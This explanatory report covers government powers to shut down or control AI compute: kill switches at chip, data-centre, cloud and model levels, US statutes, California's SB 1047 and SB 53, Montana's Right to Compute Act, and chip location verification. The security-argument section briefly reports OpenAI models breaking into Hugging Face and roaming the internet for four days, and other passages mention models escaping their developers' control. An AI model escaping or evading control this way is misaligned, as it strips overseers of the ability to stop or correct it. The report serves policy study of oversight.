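# AI companies' resistance to government control of their computing infrastructure

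## What governments can switch off, and the three arguments over it

Artificial intelligence companies run their models on specialised chips. A large data centre holds tens of thousands of these chips, which need a great deal of electricity. People in the field call the chips, buildings and power together *compute*. Governments increasingly claim powers to stop, inspect or track compute and the models that run on it, or to press them into public service. Companies have fought some of these powers, accepted others and asked for a few.

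Most of the disputes concern frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which laws usually define by training cost or by the amount of computation used to train them. A trained model consists of its weights, billions of numbers in a file. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model, which is much of the reason models are hard to stop.

"Kill switch" is the popular name for the means of stopping a model. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, describes the factory version as one big switch that shuts off all the machines, and the AI version as "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". The term covers both a shutdown capability, which is the technical means to stop a model or its machines, and a shutdown order, which is a legally binding government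 instruction to use that means. Either can exist without the other, because officials may have no right to order a shutdown that a company is able to perform, or may lawfully order one that nobody can carry out.

### Four places to stop an AI system

The chip is the deepest of the four. Very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, as GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* points out, so control at this level attracts governments. But the buyer owns the chip, so the maker would need a way to keep controlling it after the sale. Two proposed designs would give that control to whoever issues permission for the chip to run. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a chip with an "operating license" that stops working without valid authorisation, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before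 disaster strikes* (2026). Nitzberg's variant would require a signal "from the authorities" to reach each chip every minute.

A data centre's operator can cut the electricity to the servers or disconnect them from the network. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that at a local level this is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." The electric utility can also cut the power from outside, but this is less certain to work because data centres keep backup power on site. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost the grid.

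Many developers rent their compute from a cloud provider, which can also cut off their access by suspending the account or revoking the credentials, the digital keys that let a customer's software use the machines. Blocking credentials can be quite precise. Axios reported that MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that halts a single request, a session, one AI agent or a whole company account.

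The last level is the model service. Most people use a frontier model through an app or an API, an interface that carries requests from a customer's software to the developer's servers. The developer can refuse requests from one user, one country or everybody. The model's weights stay on the servers, so an ordinary user who is refused has no copy to run.

Stopping a model is different from stopping the machines it runs on. When a developer withdraws a model from its service, the machines stay on and can run something else a minute later, and any copies on infrastructure outside the developer's control keep running. When an operator turns off a data centre, everything in the building stops, including other customers' unrelated work, but the same model may keep running in another building. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) adds that the party with technical control of a switch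 need not own the model or have developed it. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on leased machines, leaving the original developer with no operational control over the adapted agent or the hardware. Such cases could be hard to find, because running a model takes far less compute than training one and can be done at smaller, more numerous and less visible sites.

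The switches can be divided among several owners. In a hypothetical case, a developer called Alder offers a model called Wren from three data centres. Alder rents from two firms, Borel, which owns two of the centres, and Castor, which owns the third.

| Who acts | What they do | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Withdraws Wren from its service | Wren at all three sites | The machines, and any copy of Wren outside Alder's control |
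| Borel | Suspends Alder's account | Everything Alder runs at two sites | Wren at Castor's site |
| Castor | Cuts its building off from the network | Outside access for every customer there | Wren at Borel's two sites |
| Castor's electric utility | Cuts the supply | The site, once backup power runs out | Wren at Borel's two sites |
| Issuer of chip licences | Refuses to renew them | Any chip that needs a licence | Any chip that does not |

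A government that wants to switch Wren off would do best to write to Alder, as long as Alder is willing to comply and still controls its own model. Otherwise, the government has to reach both Borel and Castor before Alder or Wren moves the work elsewhere.

### Four powers that are easy to confuse

A government could order Alder, Borel or Castor to stop Wren. It could demand access or information, such as test results or a record of where the weights are, while Wren kept running. It could compel service, making Alder run Wren for the army ahead of other customers or on terms Alder has refused. Or it could bar sale or use, for example by forbidding Alder to serve foreigners or forbidding government agencies to buy Wren.

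These powers can conflict, since a shutdown order takes a model away from its users while an order to serve prevents the owner from withdrawing it. An order barring only some users can also lead to a shutdown for everyone. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from giving foreign nationals access to two of its newest models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

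The other three demands depend on information, though it seems the mildest of the four. Feldgoise and colleagues list what an official would have to know before issuing a sensible shutdown order: where the incident comes from, the least disruptive way to halt it, who can carry that out and how to contact them.

### The main American legal tools

The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill that would require developers to keep a shutdown capability, was still in committee in September 2026. Meanwhile, officials have turned to older statutes written for other purposes.

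The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, gives the president broad authority to direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the powers it grants. The government can require a company to fill its order before anyone else's, and agencies do this routinely. The president can also require a company to accept and perform a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. That wording is very broad, and courts have hardly tested it. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites. A separate title of the Act lets the government gather information, and President Biden used it to make AI companies report on their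 training runs and safety tests.

It is unclear whether the Act can force a company to make something it does not already sell. Some federal agencies have assumed that it can. Baker thinks the text does not go that far, and the regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The uncertainty somewhat helps the government, because the Act carries criminal penalties and a threat to invoke it may be enough to make a company comply. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that the Pentagon made that threat against Anthropic in February 2026.

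Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it. The expiry date was September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in a stopgap funding bill it drafted in August. The resulting law funds the government until December 11, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If the Act now expires on the same date, Congress will need to renew it again within days.

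Emergency economic powers come mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. A president who declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad can block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The statute therefore suits a case about a Chinese customer much better than a dispute with an American developer about its American users. Courts have begun to read it more narrowly. The Supreme Court recently struck down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs, and Rozenshtein links that ruling to the major questions doctrine, under which judges are sceptical when the executive claims vast authority from ambiguous wording.

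Export controls require a government licence before a technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them, and they cover software and technical data as well as goods. They also apply within the United States, where showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's own country, known as a deemed export. The bureau can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first writing a general rule.

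How well export controls fit AI depends on what the government is trying to control. One party can hand model weights to another, and a Biden-era rule listed them as controlled technology before the Trump administration rescinded it. A model that answers questions over the internet is more like a service, and export controls have not traditionally reached foreigners who use American software online. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* likewise notes that the older rules developed around single transfers of an identifiable item. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology.

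The government acts as a customer when it uses procurement exclusions. It can refuse to buy a product, and it can bar its contractors from using the product in certain work they do for it. The most severe version is the supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that a supplier could endanger national security. No American company had received one until the Pentagon designated Anthropic in 2026, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. These exclusions don't switch off a product that is already running, so in the invented case Wren would keep running at all three sites, and the pressure on Alder would come from lost business.

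### The steel mills and the limit on seizure

None of these tools involves physically seizing a data centre. The leading case on whether a U.S. president can do that without a statute is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. A few hours before it was to begin, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The secretary told the company presidents to keep managing the mills on behalf of the United States. They obeyed under protest and sued. The government argued that even a brief stoppage would endanger the nation and that the president had "inherent power" to prevent it.

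The court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Black wrote for the majority that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and found it in neither. Congress had passed laws that allowed some seizures, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions, calling the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants to settle labour disputes.

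Justice Jackson argued in his concurring opinion that a president's power depends on the will of Congress. It is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and least when the president acts against Congress's will. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. Justice Douglas added that even a temporary seizure obliges the government to pay the owner, and that only Congress can raise the funds.

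*Youngstown* does not rule out every emergency action. Justice Clark, who voted with the majority, thought that where Congress has set no procedure, the president's independent power depends on how grave the situation is. Justice Burton left open the case of imminent invasion or attack. The three dissenters would have let Truman keep the mills. A president who took over Borel's data centres would still face the question of which statute allowed it, and the Defense Production Act offers less help than it did in 1952 because its title on requisitioning property lapsed on June 30, 1953 (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

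### Security, accountability and corporate control

People on both sides of these disputes use three kinds of argument, and a single speech or court filing often mixes them.

The security argument is about whether the system is safer with the switch in the government's hands or the companies'. The argument for government control is that models can escape their developers' control, so the public needs a sure way to stop them. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the federal bill, cites an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI software, and roamed the internet for four days. The argument that favors companies is that a compulsory switch would give attackers a new way in. An opinion article in CyberScoop says "You don't secure a system by building a way to break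 into it" and likens the switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip designed to let the US government unlock private messages.

An accountability claim concerns who must answer for using the switch, or for failing to use it, and by what procedure. Governments can argue that a private firm answers to its investors and has reasons to leave a dangerous model running. Vermeer, who does not speak for a government, told Hall that companies have little reason to use such a switch, even when it is easy to build, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and helps competitors. Companies reply that officials, too, should have to follow known rules. According to CEPA, a Washington policy institute, Anthropic has asked for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company can make this argument and still want the government to have the power. Days before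 the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. In the same essay, he asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

A corporate-control claim is about whether a private owner should have the last word over its infrastructure. Governments usually make this claim about defence, arguing that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military decisions through its terms of service. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon directed in January 2026 that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Companies argue that they own their products and may decide what to sell and on what conditions. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, framed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a question of whether an American company can set terms of service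 for its own products. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write the rules for military AI, rather than the Pentagon or AI companies.

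## California's shutdown requirement and Montana's right to compute

State legislatures considered AI shutdown requirements before Congress did. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In April 2025, Montana enacted the Right to Compute Act, which requires state and local officials to justify restrictions on owning or using computers. Montana's bill originally included a shutdown rule too, but legislators removed it before passing the bill.

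### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million worth of compute. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, put the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of the main threshold.

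Before starting to train such a model, a developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included plain copies, lightly fine-tuned copies and copies built into other software. When carrying out a full shutdown, the developer had to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. The developer also had to set out its conditions for shutting down a model in a written safety protocol, and show the full protocol to the Attorney General on request.

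The developer therefore chose those conditions itself. SB 1047 required a shutdown capability but gave no official the power to order a shutdown. The Attorney General would have had to ask a court for an injunction against a developer that broke the law, for instance by offering a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. The June version of the bill expressly listed a full shutdown and the deletion of a model's weights among the orders a court could make, but the final text listed neither. A judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown under the general wording, but the Attorney General would have had to argue for it.

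The bill put a similar duty on anyone who operated a large computing cluster. It defined a cluster as a set of machines that were connected by a data-centre network faster than 100 gigabits a second, could be used to train AI, and could in theory perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster that just met this threshold would take about twelve days at its theoretical maximum speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, and longer in practice.

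Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. It had to log the IP addresses from which the customer used the cluster, keep its records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request. It also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. In June, the shutdown requirement had covered only resources used for training.

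Borel and Castor, the hypothetical cloud firms that host the Wren model, would each have needed such a switch if Alder rented on that scale. The state would then have known whom to call, but the bill did not require an operator to use its switch when the state asked. An operator that built the switch and kept its records could apparently have refused the state's request and still complied with the bill.

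The Attorney General enforced these requirements. A developer could be fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the maximum was $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. The fines applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that never built the switch but caused no such harm or threat risked an injunction but not this fine. Cluster operators faced smaller penalties, starting at $50,000 and capped at $10 million for related violations.

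### Objections to the switch, the lawsuits and the state

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, argued in an August 2 letter to Wiener that kill switches "can be exploited by bad actors as easily as regulators". The strength of this security objection depends on how a company builds the switch. A remote off-command inside software that customers run on their own machines would give attackers a new target. But a company that serves a model from its own data centre can already withdraw it, and the committee had amended the bill in June so that developers could put the shutdown capability in the hardware instead of the model. SB 1047 left the design to the developer, so a careful developer could have complied without creating a new vulnerability.

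Andreessen Horowitz also argued, less convincingly, that every new model would need a switch because a developer cannot know before training whether the law will cover it. The bill used the developer's reasonable assessment of the cost at market prices when training began, and a company about to spend $100 million on computing is likely to have budgeted for it. The firm argued more persuasively that a start-up that had built its product on someone else's model could lose access overnight if a court ordered that model shut down.

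Most of the other complaints were about lawsuits. Andreessen Horowitz objected that company officers would have to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. The California Chamber of Commerce, as the committee quoted it, wanted liability to fall on the user who intended harm, not on a developer who could not foresee it. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, trade associations whose backers included Google and Meta, also opposed the bill.

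On July 23, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. One of its central concerns was that the state could enforce prescriptive guidance from a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, before any harm had occurred. The final bill dropped this division. It also replaced a required sworn statement with a signed one, and the standard of "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care". In August, Anthropic wrote that parts of the bill could "meaningfully improve our ability to prevent serious risks", but it still saw traces of enforcement before harm in the auditing rules and in the powers of the state's Government Operations Agency.

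OpenAI opposed the bill outright in a letter of August 21 that did not mention the shutdown requirement. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that frontier AI raises questions of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California (OpenAI, 2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly right, since Kwon's complaint was that a state attorney general and a state board would enforce the bill.

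In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce likewise called the requirements premature and said they duplicated federal efforts. The shutdown duty does not seem to have duplicated any federal effort. The three bills in Congress that Kwon named as alternatives concerned a federal safety institute, computing for researchers and AI education. Andreessen Horowitz went further, arguing that SB 1047 was unconstitutional because it burdened commerce between states and applied to developers with no connection to California.

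### Copies the developer does not hold

Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models, and cannot shut down the copies other people run. A law requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy would in practice ban publishing the weights of a covered model.

The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, made this objection. It argued in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) that once a third party has downloaded an open model, "by design developers no longer have control over a model". The Alliance conceded that nobody had yet openly released a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, but it expected that to change and thought the bill would freeze open development at its 2024 level.

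Legislators rewrote the definition of "full shutdown" several times in response.

| Version | What had to stop | A copy that someone else had downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The model and all its copies and derivatives, on any machine in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | Apparently included |
| Early June 2024 | The same, but only on machines of the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for models under standard, non-negotiated licences | Excluded, in wording that was hard to follow |
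| Committee amendments, June 2024 | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Disputed |
| Final, August 2024 | Training, and models and derivatives that the developer controls | Excluded |

Wiener maintained throughout that the shutdown requirement applied only to models in the developer's possession, as he told Transformer in *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, read the early June amendment as confirming the bill's original meaning. The committee assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded "will not contain an immutable kill switch".

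But the committee then adopted wording that reopened the question. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the phrase "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, so the duty to stop "a covered model" was not limited to models the developer controlled. Wiener could have answered that the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the limit applied to copies too. Still, the firm's reading was natural, and a company deciding whether to publish its weights would not have wanted to rely on the other one. The final text settled the matter by adding the same phrase to the line about covered models.

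The amendment fully met the open-weights objection but somewhat weakened the bill, because developers would have had no duty to shut down downloaded copies, which are the hardest to stop. The rules for computing clusters partly made up for this by requiring operators to be able to cut off a customer running any developer's model. However, those rules applied only to customers using enough compute to train a covered model, and running one takes far less.

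The bill addressed the remaining risk by prohibiting developers from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Companies that published weights therefore still had reason to worry about SB 1047 after the shutdown problem was resolved, because they would have had to judge in advance what strangers might do with a model they could not recall.

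### From the veto to the 2026 order

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, for reasons that did not specifically concern the shutdown duty. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, when smaller models in risky uses might be just as dangerous.

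Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The committee stressed that, unlike SB 1047, this would not require them to have that ability. By September the disclosure requirement was gone too, and the committee's analysis of the amended bill listed no duties related to shutdown.

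Newsom signed SB 53 that month. The bill kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but reserved its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, including a loss of control that kills or injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The bill also kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster. Legislators dropped the independent audits, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the duties on cluster operators, and set the maximum fine at $1 million.

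This gave California information about dangerous models but let the companies decide whether to stop them. Anthropic supported SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it further, although the committee noted that some groups' positions might not reflect the latest text. OpenAI repeated its preference for consistent national rules in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*.

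In September 2026, amid alarm over AI models escaping their developers' control, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a kill switch, which he had earlier vetoed, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order does not require a shutoff but asks experts to consider one alongside independent audits, another item that legislators had cut from SB 53, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Newsom named the experts five days later, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) describes their task as "advancing creation" of a kill switch. A developer that opposes the result will find it harder to use some of the arguments made in 2024, because there is now agreed wording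 on downloaded copies and several companies have since had to explain publicly how their models escaped.

### Montana's legal test

Montana state senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced the Right to Compute Act in January 2025. Republicans held both chambers, and Governor Greg Gianforte, also a Republican, signed the bill on April 16, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). In the preamble to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), legislators complained that federal and state governments "increasingly propose far-reaching restrictions" on computing, but acknowledged that technology industry leaders saw a high risk to public safety in some uses of powerful computers.

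The Act rests on two rights in Montana's constitution, the right to acquire and protect property and the right to free expression. Legislators found that these rights include a fundamental right to own and use computational resources. A restriction on lawful private computing must therefore be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts apply a similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that burden fundamental rights such as free speech, and governments often lose under it.

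A court applying the test would have to work through several questions:

- Did a Montana public body act? The Act binds the state, counties, cities and towns, and it applies to permits and administrative practices as well as to laws. It does not bind federal agencies.
- Did the action restrict the common or intended use of computational resources for a lawful purpose? These resources include hardware, software, networks and machine learning, so a data centre and a model would both qualify.
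- Was the interest compelling? The Act defines this as an interest "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve.
- Did the restriction go further than the interest required?

The Act describes the restrictions it limits as ones "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", a phrase that could matter a good deal in court. A data-centre owner would read it as a description of every restriction on computing. A county could read it as an extra condition, requiring the owner to prove first that the restriction infringed one of those rights. The county could also argue that a company is not a citizen.

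The Act lists some interests that count as compelling, including stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and preventing "common law nuisances created by physical datacenter infrastructure". A nuisance in this sense is an unreasonable interference with other people's use of their property, and constant noise from cooling fans might be one. The county would still have to show that its remedy was narrow. A limit on noise at night looks much more likely to pass this test than a ban on data centres.

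The test gives a less certain result for a duty like California's. Officials could argue that the duty restricts nothing, because a developer that must keep a shutdown capability can still run its model. The developer could reply that the Act's definition of government action includes any "condition" that restricts normal use. A shutdown order would plainly be a restriction, and officials would have to prove that it was necessary and that a milder step, such as blocking one user, would have failed. The Act has no emergency procedure, so an official who needed to act quickly would probably have to do so and defend the decision in court afterwards.

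### Montana's own shutdown clause

The bill's original title mentioned a requirement for "shutdown capabilities" for critical infrastructure controlled by AI. The early text required anyone who deployed an AI system to run such a facility to ensure that they could disable the system. A marked-up draft from the Montana Legislature shows that legislators first narrowed the clause to "critical" AI systems. They then removed the requirement.

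The enacted version instead requires the deployer to have a risk management policy. The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the deployer need not write it until after the system is in use. A plan written to meet federal requirements is enough. Many chatbots are exempt because the definition of critical AI excludes systems that answer questions in ordinary language under a policy prohibiting unlawful content. The Act sets no penalty for failing to write a policy.

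Even before the cuts, Montana's shutdown requirement was much narrower than California's. It would have required operators of facilities such as dams and power stations to be able to take an AI system off the controls. The model's developer would have had no duty, and the model could have kept running everywhere else. Such a rule is compatible with an owner's right to compute, and the first draft contained both.

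Legislators also gave officials more grounds for regulating. Early drafts allowed restrictions only for a compelling interest "in public health or safety". The final Act replaced those words with the list of approved interests. The change probably matters more to local governments than to people worried about runaway models, since public safety would have justified a shutdown under either version.

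The state's lawyers placed Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) under "State Agency Actions Affecting Private Property". It is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or pass an exception, unless a court agrees that the constitution contains such a right. Congress could also override it, as it could have overridden SB 1047.

### A lobby against moratoriums

By 2026 the state restriction AI companies feared most was a refusal to let them build data centres. In Texas, where officials can also cut data centres' power in a grid emergency, Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals for new ones in early August. Abbott had championed the industry, but a few weeks after the halt he said data-centre companies had "dug their own grave". Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who had celebrated a $20 billion Amazon investment the year before, signed an order that month to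 tighten the rules for development.

On September 28, OpenAI, SoftBank, the investment firm Blackstone and Blackstone's data-centre company QTS joined several construction unions to launch a lobbying group, the American Infrastructure Alliance. The group called itself the first nationwide coalition of labour and business of its kind (American Infrastructure Alliance, 2026). According to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026), it planned to begin in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina.

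The Alliance offers to help state and local officials write standards for data centres in 2027, and in return it hopes to prevent moratoriums on construction. Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*, more bluntly describes the group's first job as stopping states from blocking data centres. Both accounts are consistent with what its members told Nichols. Tag Greason, QTS's co-chief executive, called for "clear expectations for everyone involved", while Kenneth Cooper, president of the electrical workers' union, warned that "blanket bans" would threaten middle-class jobs.

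This extends a position OpenAI held in 2024. In his letter against SB 1047, Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, but that states could help "build essential AI infrastructure, such as data centers and power plants". States have since used their authority over land and electricity to slow that construction, and OpenAI now has to persuade them one at a time. In Montana a moratorium would have to pass the statutory test, and a developer could challenge it in court. The Alliance is relying on public opinion, which starts out against it. In its own poll in Ohio, 67 percent of respondents viewed data centres unfavourably and 18 percent favourably. The numbers reversed when the pollsters described data centres that promised to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and generate tax revenue.

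## Nvidia and the tracking or disabling of chips

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that run advanced AI, and US export controls are meant to keep its best ones out of China. But a buyer in a permitted country can secretly resell them to China, and US officials have few ways of finding out. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act to make exported chips easier to trace. That August, Nvidia published a statement opposing kill switches, which can disable chips remotely, although the bill did not require them.

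In public debate, people have often treated location verification and remote disabling as the same function. Location verification checks that a chip is where its owner says it is, while remote disabling stops the chip from a distance. A chip can have either function without the other, so verifying its location does not by itself prevent it from working elsewhere.

### What the Chip Security Act asked for

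The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, before they were exported or transferred abroad. Companies with export licences would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with. The department could keep a record of every exported chip's location and user.

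None of these duties would stop a chip from working. The bill addressed disabling only in a second stage, when the Commerce and Defense Departments would spend up to a year studying further mechanisms. These included "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include slowing them down or shutting them off. The study had to consider whether each method would introduce new vulnerabilities and how easily someone could defeat it. If the Commerce Secretary then judged a mechanism appropriate, the department had to require it within two years, without another vote in Congress. The bill did not order a kill switch, but a company could reasonably object that officials might use this process to impose one.

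Senator Tom Cotton presented tracking as a way to sell more chips. In his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries*, he argued that with better security, the country could "continue to expand access to U.S. technology". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that without location checks, officials must either restrict exports broadly, which drives buyers to Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling.

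Lawmakers loosened most of the requirements as the bill advanced. The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2025) would have accepted an American company's certification that it kept secure control of its own chips. By March 2026, the bill also accepted periodic audits at the buyer's site. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims any legal experience, quotes the March text and compares it with the original.

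| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement takes effect | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| What counts as compliance | Location verification | Audits, location checks or another listed method, as Commerce decides |
| When someone must report to Commerce | On credible information of diversion or tampering | Whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination |
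| Study of further mechanisms | Due within one year | Due within two years |
| If the study finds a suitable mechanism | Commerce must require it | Commerce may require it |

Rehman blames the longer deadlines on industry pressure and thinks audits should be unannounced, since an owner who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive. However, the March wording made the reporting rule stricter by eventually requiring a company to report a chip that failed to check in, even if the company had not learned anything incriminating. The original wording required a report only once it had.

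The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this version 42 to 0 on March 26, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, the bill's lead sponsor in the House. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting such chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military.

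### How a delay can show where a chip is

The July 2025 draft listed "ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server" among the acceptable methods. A ping is a short message that asks for a reply. The method uses the time the reply takes, and works roughly as follows:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
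3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one.

A valid signature shows that the reply came from that particular chip, and the fresh number shows that nobody recorded the reply in advance. The server then works out how far away the chip could possibly be:

greatest distance = (round-trip time × signal speed) ÷ 2

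Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. A signal can cover about 2,000 km in a 10-millisecond round trip, so a chip that replies to a server in that time is within about 1,000 km of it.

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables bend, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 2 of the 10 milliseconds, the limit would fall to 800 km, but a cautious operator would not assume this. The operator might even want a wider margin, because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second, and a smuggler with a radio link the whole way could be up to 1,500 km away.

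The main concern is that an owner could make a distant chip look near, which is hard to do with this method because relaying messages only adds time. By delaying the reply, an owner can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

Using response times to show that a chip is outside China is easier when the server measuring them is far from the Chinese border. A reply that reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot have come from a data centre in China, because Hainan, the closest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away. Hanoi is a little over 100 km from the border, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out China, and ordinary processing delays could easily take that long.

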